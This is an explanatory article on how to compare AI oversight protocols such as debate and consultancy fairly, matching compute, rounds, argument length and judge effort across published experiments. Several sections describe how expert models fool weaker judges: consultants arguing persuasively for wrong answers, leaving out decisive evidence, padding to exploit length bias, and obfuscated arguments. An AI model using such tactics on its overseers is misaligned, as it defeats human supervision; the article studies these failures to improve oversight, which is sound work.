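# Fair comparison of AI oversight protocols: matching compute, rounds, argument length and judge effort

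## Debate, consultancy and the ways a comparison can be uneven

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than they do. Developers train models largely on human ratings of their answers, and these ratings lose their value when raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. One proposed remedy is an oversight protocol, a set procedure in which a weaker judge questions stronger experts or reads what they write, then decides which answer is right. Judge and experts can each be people or AI models. Researchers usually rank protocols by how often the judge gets the answer right, but protocols also differ in the resources they use. A protocol that gives the judge more text to read, or the experts more computing, may score higher for that reason and not because its procedure is better.

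### One story, two answers

Much of the evidence comes from a single kind of task. A judge who has not read a short story must choose between two answers to a question about it, one of them correct. The experts have read the story and can quote from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a man called Gorb poses as an alien to get a job. An expert argues that the narrator does not see Gorb as a hero, and quotes the narrator: "I draw the line at getting bilked myself." The judge must decide how much the quote proves without seeing the surrounding text.

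The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Experimenters use its science-fiction stories because nobody can answer a question about an invented world from general knowledge. They also keep only hard questions, which most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but annotators with unlimited time got right. QuALITY offers four answers to each question, and experimenters keep the correct one and the wrong one that annotators found most tempting. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and the judge began within five percentage points of 50/50 in 91% of the debates.

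This setup creates the gap between judge and expert by withholding a text from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue that the gap between people and a superhuman AI would also include reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so they added tasks in which the judge sees everything the experts see.

### Debate and consultancy

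In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and can respond to each other before the judge decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it as a safety method in 2018 because they expected refuting a lie to be easier than telling one well. In the version Michael and colleagues ran, the judge first states how likely each answer seems. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters take turns until the judge ends the debate. A round is one cycle in which each expert speaks once. The judge reads a transcript of the arguments and quotations, but not any private reasoning that a model may write beforehand.

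In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer with no opponent. The judge asks questions and decides whether to believe the consultant. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in this position, which makes consultancy a natural baseline for debate.

In most experiments the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. If consultants always defended the right answer, a judge could score 100% by always agreeing. When the answer is assigned at random, that strategy scores 50%, the same as always siding with the first speaker in a debate. Both protocols therefore have the same baseline, and a higher score has to come from the judge's reading of the arguments. Michael and colleagues also meant consultancy to act as a worst case of reinforcement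 learning from human feedback (the standard method of training models on human ratings), in which a model could learn to argue persuasively for falsehoods that its raters fail to catch.

However, assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues concede. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that making a consultant defend an answer it would not give can make consultancy look worse than it is. The alternative is open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. When Kenton and colleagues tried this, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, so judges who went along with it did well. On those tasks, open consultancy gave higher accuracy than a debate in which one side could also choose its answer. But the judges believed the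 consultant about as readily when it was wrong. In the debates, they caught wrong choices far more often but were somewhat less accurate when the choice was right.

The open version is the better baseline for estimating how often a judge will be right with today's mostly accurate models. The 50/50 version suits studies of what happens when the expert argues for something false, but it overstates debate's advantage if that is rare.

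### Judge accuracy and its two reference points

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. For consultancy, experimenters average the cases where the consultant argued for the right answer with those where it argued for the wrong one. An accuracy of 76% is hard to interpret alone, since guessing already gives 50%, so careful studies also report accuracy for an unaided judge, who sees only the question and the two answers, and for a judge who also reads the full story. The second judge's accuracy is roughly the best anyone could hope for.

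Khan and colleagues measured 48% for unaided model judges, which also suggests that the models had not memorised the stories in training, and 92.5% for a model judge with the full text. They then express each protocol by how much of that distance it covers:

gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − unaided accuracy) ÷ (full-text accuracy − unaided accuracy)

With model judges, debate recovered about 60% of the gap between unaided accuracy and the ceiling, while consultancy, with a headline accuracy of 54%, recovered about 13%. The reference points for human judges are less reliable. The unaided human figure of 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, which the team ran after the main experiment. The team took the 89% ceiling from QuALITY's own annotators and expects people to do at least that well on its more tightly filtered questions.

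Both reference points matter more when nothing is hidden from the judge. A judge who can see the whole problem may do better alone, so a protocol that beats consultancy may still not help. For this reason, newer work also reports how the judge does alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports this alongside results for debate and double consultancy, a baseline in which two experts argue without seeing each other's arguments.

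### Three comparisons and what came after

In the main comparison by Michael and colleagues, nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them undergraduates from its debate team, served as both experts and judges between February and August 2023. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates, against 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants with the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. The ten-point gap deserves some caution, because the team devised the consultancy condition only in June and the line-up of debaters changed during the study. The team ran partial controls for this, but did not run the two protocols side by side throughout.

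The same team also used GPT-4 as the expert in 87 debates and 76 consultancies. In these sessions the gap disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 argued badly for false answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

Khan and colleagues found the gap again with model experts, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, which they made more persuasive by sampling many arguments and keeping the most convincing. Each session ran for three rounds. They recruited 30 human judges, kept 21 after training and testing, and collected 953 judgements on 47 questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, which is barely above chance. Debate kept its lead when the team repeated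 the model-judge test on 400 questions. The error analysis suggests why debate did better. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, whereas an opposing debater would have had every reason to quote it.

Stories with a hidden text favor debate, so Kenton and colleagues also tested it in less favorable settings. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, using only models as experts and judges. The expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and the four judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Three tasks, including QuALITY, hid an article from the judge. Five hid nothing and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the ninth combined text with images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task.

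Compared with leaving the judge unaided, debate had mixed results. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly (p = 0.037) and gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant gain, while the weakest judge and the judge that matched the experts both did worse than they did alone. On tasks with an article, giving it to the judge beat every protocol.

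All of these results come from models of 2023 and 2024, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the old ranking holds in part. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of expert and judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They hid no information from the judge and let the consultant argue for its own answer. In their form of debate, a critic could agree or disagree with that answer. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three pairings and had no measurable effect on the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Since the consultant never had to argue for a position it rejected, the gains do not depend on assigning its side by coin toss. Five pairings are few, though, and the team acknowledge that this limits their explanation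 of why debate helped on some pairings and not others.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, again tested human judges, with 507 participants over five experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge answered before and after seeing the arguments, so their first answer served as an unaided baseline. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Because the debate group started ten points lower, the before-and-after changes are a poor measure of debate's advantage. The final scores differ by about nine points, but the changes differ by nearly nineteen. Model judges showed no consistent pattern. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%,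 a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

### What can differ besides the protocol

Two protocols can differ in the experts' compute, the number of rounds, the length of the transcript, and the judge's time or compute. A difference in any of these can create or remove a gap in accuracy.

Debate produces two arguments per round where consultancy produces one, and best-of-N sampling (drawing several candidate arguments and showing the judge only the most persuasive) multiplies the compute again. Debate may therefore win because its arguments are better selected, not because the experts oppose each other. Extra compute does not always help the protocol that gets it, though. Khan and colleagues found that heavier optimisation made debate judges more accurate and consultancy judges less accurate, since it helped consultants most when they were arguing for the wrong answer. The gap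 between the two protocols can therefore be wider when their experts are equally optimised than when neither is optimised.

The number of rounds matters because debaters who speak simultaneously cannot answer each other until the second round, so a one-round comparison could hide any effect of rebuttal. But rounds are a poor measure of length. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges ended debates after 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies after 4.0, and the team use the ratio of these numbers to describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies. The two debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters per round and the consultant about 1,000, so on those averages a debate contained roughly 89% as much expert text as a consultancy.

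A longer transcript can raise accuracy simply because the judge sees more of the story. It can also tilt a verdict towards the wordier expert, because model judges tend to favour longer arguments whatever their quality. Khan and colleagues gave each debater half the consultant's word limit, whereas Kenton and colleagues set the same limit per turn for everyone, which allows a debate twice as much expert text as a consultancy.

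Judge effort is the easiest of the four to overlook. A judge who questions a consultant for an hour may be as accurate as one who skims a debate in ten minutes, and comparing accuracy alone would not show that the first judge spent six times as long.

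## Deciding what to hold equal and counting what each protocol spends

Which of these resources to hold equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. A team deciding how to use its annotators' time needs to match different resources than a team asking whether an opponent helps the judge at all.

### Choosing the match to suit the question

If human attention is the scarce resource, the comparison should match the judge's effort and leave the experts' compute unlimited. Khan and colleagues paid their annotators $35 an hour for more than a thousand hours of judging, or over $35,000 in wages. At that expense, a debate that uses five times the compute of a consultancy may still be the better choice if judges get more answers right in the same number of minutes.

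Extra sampling made Khan's consultants more misleading, which complicates letting the experts use as much compute as they like. A team that wants a working procedure should give the consultant whatever amount of extra sampling helps the judge most, which may be none. But if the sampling is meant to imitate training pressure, which would teach a consultant to persuade, both protocols should get the same amount.

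Testing whether adversarial argument itself helps also requires matching the experts' compute. Huang and colleagues (2023), cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that models debating to improve their own reasoning did no better than majority voting with the same number of model responses. In majority voting, a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 debate itself, with GPT-4 as the judge, on ten standard benchmarks. Debate did worse than the best single-model method on all of them except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Because the models in both studies were trying to improve their own answers, the results don't settle whether debate helps a weaker judge, but they do show that a debate can use more compute without the opposing arguments improving the answers.

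A protocol can also supply a training signal, with the judge's verdicts rewarding or penalising the experts as they learn. Its resource use then has two parts, the one-off amount for training and the amount for each later use. Training may need many thousands of debates, while a later use may need none. A team therefore learns little about either part by comparing the resources used in one debate with those used in one consultancy.

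### Why the resources cannot all match at once

A debate round has two speeches and a consultancy round has one, so if both protocols have the same number of rounds and the same transcript length, each debater gets half as much space as the consultant. Making every speech the same length would give debaters and consultants equal space, but the debate transcript would then be twice as long as the consultancy transcript. Doubling the number of consultancy rounds as well would equalise both speech and transcript length, but it would give the judge more turns to question the consultant.

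The table sets out these choices for a debate of three rounds, using the word limits from Khan's experiments.

| What matches | Debate | Consultancy | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and rounds | 3 rounds, 150 words a speech, 900 in total | 3 rounds, 300 words a speech, 900 in total | Each debater has 450 words, the consultant 900 |
| Speeches and rounds | 3 rounds, 300 words a speech, 1,800 in total | 3 rounds, 300 words a speech, 900 in total | The judge reads twice as much in debate |
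| Speeches and transcript | 3 rounds, 150 words a speech, 900 in total | 6 rounds, 150 words a speech, 900 in total | Consultancy has twice the rounds |

Halving a speech reduces the evidence it can present. Khan's team estimated, in its instructions to experts, that a short paragraph with one quotation takes about 100 words. A debater with 150 words can therefore explain one quotation properly and perhaps fit in another, but must also answer the opponent. A consultant with 300 words has room for about three quotations.

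The shorter speeches are less of a loss for the judge. In a debate, the judge always reads up to 450 words for the right answer. In a consultancy, a coin toss assigns the consultant's side, so the judge reads either up to 900 words for the right answer or none, and the average limit is also 450. Matching transcript length therefore matches the average amount of argument for the truth, although the amount varies far more in consultancy.

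Matching transcript length is better when the judge's reading time is the constraint. Matching speech length suits a study of what an expert can do with a given amount of space. Either way, a team should publish the quantity it left unequal.

### What debate theory limits

The theory of debate limits the judge's computation but not the debaters'. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with an algorithm that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters may use "arbitrary computational power".

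Under these assumptions, a judge working alone can settle only questions in P, which a computer can answer in polynomial time. A judge who checks the answer of a single expert can settle questions in NP, where a right answer comes with a proof short enough to check. Debate reaches PSPACE, which covers every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

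Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over how many primes lie below a very large number. One debater states a total for the whole range and a total for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent names that half. The first debater then splits that half the same way, and this continues until the debaters disagree about a single number. For a range of about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers, this takes roughly 100 halvings. The judge does a little addition and subtraction at each step and, at the end, checks whether one number is prime. The debaters, however, need to know counts that nobody could get by testing the numbers one at a time.

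A count based on this result would include the judge's work but not the experts' compute. That makes sense for a study of scarce human attention, but the result assumes perfect play. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Assuming unlimited compute also ignores the possibility that an honest debater might need far more than any real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the honest debater's compute as well. It describes a protocol by the time its debaters need, the time its judge needs and the number of questions humans must answer. The honest debater must win within its own time limit even if the opponent has unlimited compute.

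In the simplest case, human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, and the debaters have explicit instructions to follow. For a task that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, the three quantities then grow as follows:

- the debaters' time, in proportion to *T* log *T*
- the judge's time, in proportion to *S* log *T*
- the number of human judgements, not at all

The honest debater thus does only slightly more work than the task requires, and a longer task needs no more human judgements than a short one. In the paper's example, a model writes a legal contract, and a human rater would look at a fixed number of its sentences, however long the contract was. The main restriction is that the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could have checked in full, given enough time.

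Comparisons of oversight protocols should record the experts' compute, the judge's compute and the human judgements separately, because a single total would hide that one of them stays constant while the others grow.

Giving two debaters equal compute does not guarantee an equal contest. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest opponent cannot find the false one. This takes the dishonest debater little compute, but no realistic amount may be enough for the honest debater to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy in which one debater makes the subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to locate the flaw.

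An honest estimator can then win on average with compute comparable to the opponent's. An honest debater making the subclaims has a guarantee only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimated probabilities would not overturn the conclusion. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

Experiments usually give both debaters the same model and settings. This matches their compute but doesn't show how much the honest debater needs to win. Researchers could test this by fixing the compute budget of the debater with the wrong answer and varying the honest debater's.

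A judge can also read much less than the full transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only the bits of a debate that the judge inspects and puts no limit on the rest. In one of its protocols, the first debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the second points to a step that does not follow from the steps before it. The judge reads which step the second debater chose and checks only that step. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits. With about a million steps, that is 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long.

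Judges in the experiments of Khan and Kenton read the whole transcript, so its length is a reasonable measure of how much they read. In a protocol where the judge checks only one disputed line, transcript length would overstate the judge's reading. The words the experts write should therefore be counted separately from the words the judge reads.

Recent theory has the same priorities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lets the judge consult human judgement and aims to solve many kinds of problem with few consultations. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol in which the debaters run in polynomial time and the number of consultations grows more slowly than the size of the task. These theorems describe how resource use grows with the size of a problem. They do not show how much of an expert's compute is equivalent to a minute of a judge's time, so experimenters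 have to measure both.

### Counting one published experiment

Khan and colleagues published enough detail to estimate the resources one debate and one consultancy use at the study's main settings. The settings below come from the paper and its appendix. The team did not publish the totals, which are calculated here from those settings.

Each speech was chosen by best-of-16 selection. To get 16 arguments of acceptable length, the team drew three candidates for each one it needed, or 48 per speech. A scoring model then rated each of the 16 remaining arguments in a separate call. Over three rounds, a debate has six speeches and a consultancy has three.

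| Quantity for one session | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches in the transcript | 6 | 3 |
| Candidate arguments drawn | 288 | 144 |
| Word limit for each argument | 150 | 300 |
| Cap on argument words drawn | 43,200 | 43,200 |
| Scoring calls | 96 | 48 |
| Cap on expert words the judge reads | 900 | 900 |
| Story tokens, counted once per shared prompt | 42,000 | 21,000 |
| Story tokens, counted once per candidate | 2,016,000 | 1,008,000 |
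| Hidden reasoning | No stated limit | No stated limit |

Khan and colleagues matched the amount of expert text the judge reads, but not the experts' compute. The word limits equalise everything that depends on the length of the arguments, but debate has twice as many speeches, which doubles whatever is done per speech, including generating candidates and making scoring calls.

The cap of 43,200 words is nominal, because some candidates ran over the limit before the team rejected or shortened them. The prompts set targets of about 100 words for a debater and 200 for a consultant. If every candidate had hit its target exactly, each protocol would have produced 28,800 words of argument.

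The largest uncertainty in the compute count is how many times the system processes the story. The story's median length is about 7,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and every expert's prompt includes it. The published procedure draws all 48 candidates for a speech from a single prompt. If the system processes that prompt once per speech, it handles 42,000 story tokens in a debate, but if it reprocesses the prompt for every candidate, it handles about two million.

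This choice also changes how many tokens debate uses relative to consultancy. At roughly four tokens to three words, 43,200 words of argument is about 57,600 tokens. Adding the story once per shared prompt gives 99,600 tokens for debate and 78,600 for consultancy, a ratio of about 1.3. Adding it once per candidate gives a ratio of about 1.9. Both ratios weight input and output tokens equally, although their prices usually differ, and leave out the scoring calls and the rest of each prompt.

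The experts' hidden reasoning, which the judge never sees, pushes the ratio further towards two. The experts used it to plan their arguments and choose quotations, and the word limits did not apply to it. If each candidate came with 200 words of hidden reasoning (an invented figure), debate would use 57,600 extra words and consultancy 28,800, raising the lower ratio from about 1.3 to about 1.5. Publishing the actual token counts would make such guesses unnecessary.

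The totals also depend on what counts as one use of a protocol. With model judges, Khan and colleagues ran a separate consultancy for each of the two answers, so consultancy used 288 candidates per question, the same as debate, and its cap on sampled argument words was twice debate's. Those are the totals for the experiment, but someone using consultancy to settle a question would run it once, as the team did for each verdict from a human judge. The table therefore gives totals for a single session.

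The judge's work also differs between protocols. Model judges read each debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped, to offset their preference for one position. In consultancy, a judge questions the consultant between rounds. In the version where the human who gives the verdict reads only a finished transcript, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions. These questions appear not to count toward the 900 words, since three speeches of 300 words already reach that total.

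If the consultant used best-of-32, consultancy would draw 288 candidates, the same number as debate, and the judge would still read at most 900 words. But those candidates could total 86,400 words, twice the maximum for debate.

The team did match the experts' compute in a different comparison, between two ways of making a debater more persuasive. One was best-of-N, and the other had a model criticise an argument so that the debater could rewrite it. They measured compute in model calls, so best-of-16 matched a mixture of the two methods with four first drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites. Counting calls is sensible when the methods make similar calls, but it works less well between debate and consultancy, where a consultant's call may produce twice as many words as a debater's.

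### Training costs and the cost of each use

Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls in their study, but did not report what each protocol cost. This prompted a public exchange after the paper appeared. An online commentator called the omission odd and published rough estimates made by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Compared with asking the judge the question directly, the estimated costs were:

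| Protocol | Multiple of a direct question |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the article | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Consultancy | 6 to 8 |
| Debate | 8 to 10 |
| Open consultancy and open debate | 7 to 11 |

These figures assume that the experts and the judge take the same compute to run. The commentator added that best-of-N would multiply the figures by N, and that larger expert models would raise them further.

The estimates are useful mainly as a reminder that any of these protocols uses several times as much compute as a direct question. Multiplying the whole figure by N overstates the compute for best-of-N, which repeats the experts' writing but not the judge's final reading. The estimate for reading the article also seems too low for QuALITY. A story of 7,000 tokens makes the judge's prompt many times longer than a question and two answers, so a ratio of 1.5 would require a short article or a judge who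 writes a great deal before answering.

A member of Kenton's team replied without endorsing the numbers, noting that the cost of reading an article depends on its length. Their main objection was that the cost of fine-tuning would be a better figure, because the team wants to use these protocols for training, which spreads the cost over all later uses of the trained model. A typical use would then take a single answer from that model, although a developer could still run a debate for monitoring. The team expected to estimate the fine-tuning cost in its next project.

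In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, a model can state its answer without a debate. They also suggest saving human time during training by teaching a second model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates.

The doubly-efficient protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses human judgements in training but keeps running the debate afterwards. Nobody judges these later debates, and the system accepts the first debater's answer unless the second finds a flaw. The human effort is therefore spread over later uses, but every question needs compute for a new debate.

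Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 debates, each with the 288 candidate arguments counted above, and the model later answers 100 million questions. If the debates stop after training, they add about 0.3 candidate arguments per answer. If a full debate accompanies every answer, it adds 288 per answer. The first figure leaves out the computation needed to update the model, so the true training compute would be higher.

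When a model has that many uses and the debates stop after training, the important measures are how truthful the trained model is and how many human verdicts its training took. The fact that debate samples twice as many candidates as consultancy hardly matters. Kenton and colleagues did not train their experts, so their accuracy figures are only indirect evidence of how truthful a trained model would be.

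## Matching how much text the judge reads

Judges decide from the transcript, so its length affects a verdict more directly than the experts' compute does. A longer transcript gives the judge more evidence but also more opportunity for verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer arguments regardless of their content. These two effects are hard to tell apart. If a debater who writes 300 words beats an opponent who writes 100, the extra 200 words may have contained a decisive quotation or only repetition.

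Extra evidence and verbosity bias distort comparisons in different ways. Extra evidence usually helps the judge, so it makes whichever protocol supplies more text look better. Verbosity bias helps the side that writes more, whether or not that side is right. Giving two debaters equal space largely cancels this bias. A consultant has no opponent, so a long speech could make the judge more likely to believe the consultant's answer whether it is true or false.

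### Longer arguments and newer judges

Khan and colleagues ran into the problem while trying to improve their debaters. When a debater rewrote a draft after a second model criticised it, the new argument won more often, but it was also much longer, and the team could not tell whether it was any better. They therefore held a tournament between six debaters, created by instructing Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters argued over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Their Elo ratings, a measure from chess in which a higher rating predicts more wins, rose with argument length.

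The team took this as a sign that the judge preferred long arguments even to shorter, more truthful ones. The tournament results don't establish whether that is right, because the longer arguments also had room for more quotations. But they do show that a debater can rank higher just by writing more.

Two studies from 2026 measured length bias in newer model judges and came to different conclusions. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one.

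| Judge | Net pairs, out of 50, in which it picked the longer answer | Length bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | −2 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | −0.12 |

The margins for Claude and GPT-4o are too small to be good evidence that they prefer shorter answers, but those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to attribute to chance. Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five models picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that didn't favour longer answers usually recognised when the extra text mattered.

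In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested the judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. The largest correlation for any judge between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen a great deal since 2023.

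All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, so the choice of models cannot explain the disagreement, but the difference in measures probably can. Soumik's pairs hold the substance roughly constant, while MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length. A judge can usually prefer the better answer and still favour padding when the answers are otherwise similar.

The near-zero correlations are also odd. People tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge that agrees with them on about four in five comparisons should show some correlation with length even if it has no length bias of its own. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 between unrelated quantities, which is larger than any of the 21 values. Norman and colleagues also caution that they used a single set of judging instructions and switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models.

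*AudioJudge* (2025) supports the idea that length matters most when the contest is close. On pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equal, every audio model tested as a judge preferred the longer answer (p < 0.01). This bias barely changed the judges' overall ranking of the systems, because only about a fifth of the pairs were ties. A debate between two copies of the same model may often be close, especially when the wrong answer is tempting.

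All of these studies used judges of chatbot or spoken answers, not judges of debates. Length bias clearly persists in some recent models, but a team cannot assume that its own judge has it, or that it does not. A debate experiment makes this easy to check, because the experimenters know which answer is right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a suitable measure:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

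If, for example, a judge is right in 85% of the debates where the correct debater wrote more and in 70% of those where the correct debater wrote less, the bias is 15 points. Overall accuracy can hide this bias if correct debaters usually write more, because most debates are then of the kind the judge gets right more often. The paper demonstrates this with a related bias, towards the more informative answer. Its judges scored above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, but just above chance when it was wrong in half of them.

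### Setting a limit and enforcing it

The standard control gives the single consultant twice each debater's allowance, so the judge can read the same amount of expert text per round under both protocols. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn and the consultant 1,500. Up to 250 of a debater's characters, or 500 of a consultant's, could be verified quotations from the story. Khan and colleagues also doubled the limit, from 150 words for each debater to 300 for the consultant. Kenton and colleagues did not, so debate's longer transcripts could explain part of its lead over consultancy in their study.

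The simplest way to limit argument length is to state a word limit in the prompt, though models do not always keep to it. Carro and colleagues instruct each debater not to exceed a set number of words, and not to close with a summary, since more rounds will follow. Some models comply better than others. In the tournament above, GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to its target, while Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words too many. If two models get the same instruction, the one that overshoots gains an advantage unrelated to its reasoning. Other instructions can also lead a model to ignore the limit. When Khan and colleagues gave debaters five points of criticism to use in a rewrite, the debaters addressed all five and ignored the word count, so the team cut the criticism to two points.

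One study gave a target length in the prompt and also enforced a range. It asked debaters for 100 words and accepted 70 to 150, and it asked consultants for 200 words and accepted 140 to 300. These ranges are practical, but the longest accepted argument is more than twice as long as the shortest. Best-of-N sampling could therefore raise the average length without breaking the limits, because a scoring model that favours length will tend to pick drafts near the upper limit.

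To get enough arguments in range, the team used rejection sampling, drawing extra drafts and discarding those that broke the rules. This uses more compute and can change the kind of argument the judge sees. A debater defending a false answer may run out of things to say and write only 60 words. Rejecting that draft removes a weak argument, so the false side could look stronger than the model usually makes it.

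When too few drafts survived, the team filled the gap with rejected ones. They cut overlong drafts to the limit and added a visible truncation marker. If the cut fell inside a quotation, the code closed the quotation there so that the remaining part could still be verified. Truncation enforces the maximum length but removes the end of an argument, which may be where the debater answers the opponent, and a judge may hold the marker against that debater. It also can't fix drafts that are too short, which go in unchanged.

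A stated length limit is therefore weak evidence that the judge read equal amounts of text under two protocols. It helps to report the average length each side wrote, separately for right and wrong answers, and the share of arguments that had to be truncated.

### Human judges with short and long arguments

Khan and colleagues tested argument length with people as well as models. During a five-week trial period before their main experiment, they surveyed their 21 human judges, and 16 replied. Of these, 56% found longer debate arguments easier to judge, 38% saw no difference, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. Finding an argument easier to judge does not make a verdict more accurate, so the team ran an experiment.

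The team kept every argument to 80–110 words in one condition and 300–350 in the other. Judges read finished transcripts on 32 questions and gave 578 judgements. Debate beat consultancy in this run, as in every run that included both protocols. Across the team's runs with GPT-4 experts, judges of finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time.

The paper shows the results for short and long arguments only in a chart and draws no conclusion about length. There were too few judgements to detect a small difference anyway. If they were split evenly between the two lengths and the two protocols, each combination had about 145, and chance could easily produce a gap of seven percentage points between short and long debates. The uncertainty is larger still because the judgements were repeated on the same 32 questions.

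Debate also had an advantage in the short and long conditions, because debaters and consultants wrote arguments of the same length, so a debate gave the judge about twice as much to read. A week later the team ran another experiment to rule out longer transcripts as the reason debate had been winning. For the first time, they limited debaters to 150 words and consultants to 300. Debate won again, but this run had only 16 questions and 318 judgements. If the judgements were split evenly between protocols, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about eight points either way, before allowing for repeated questions. The team had also rewritten the debaters' prompt, so any difference from the previous run could come from either change.

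The main experiment, which kept the same limits and was about three times as large, is better evidence. Debate beat consultancy both when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could question the experts as they went (p = 0.048). On these stories, debate does not need a larger word allowance to beat consultancy with human judges. The experiment tested only one allowance, so it doesn't show how much length matters.

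### Equal limits and unequal use

Experts do not always use their full character limit. In the study by Michael and colleagues, that limit was 1,500 characters per round in both protocols, including up to 500 of quotation. The first two rows below are the study's averages per round, and the third is calculated from them. The quotation figures count only passages that had not yet appeared in the session.

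| Per round | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert text, limit 1,500 characters | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| New quotation, limit 500 characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| New quotation as a share of expert text | 27% | 40% | 11% | 18% |

Human debaters used 88% of their allowance and consultants 67%, yet consultants quoted more of the story. The team suggests that a judge has little reason to trust a lone consultant's claims, so the consultant must rely on evidence. In a debate, a claim gains credibility if the opponent fails to refute it, even without a supporting quotation.

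Consultancies also ran for more rounds, which widened the difference in evidence. Over a whole session, the judge saw 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy. Multiplying the per-round averages by the number of rounds gives about 2,600 characters of unquoted text in a debate and 2,400 in a consultancy, so almost all the extra length of consultancies was quotation.

Debate judges saw less of the story than consultancy judges, so the amount of evidence cannot explain debate's ten-point lead. The choice of evidence could explain it, since a consultant defending the wrong answer can quote at length and still leave out the decisive sentence.

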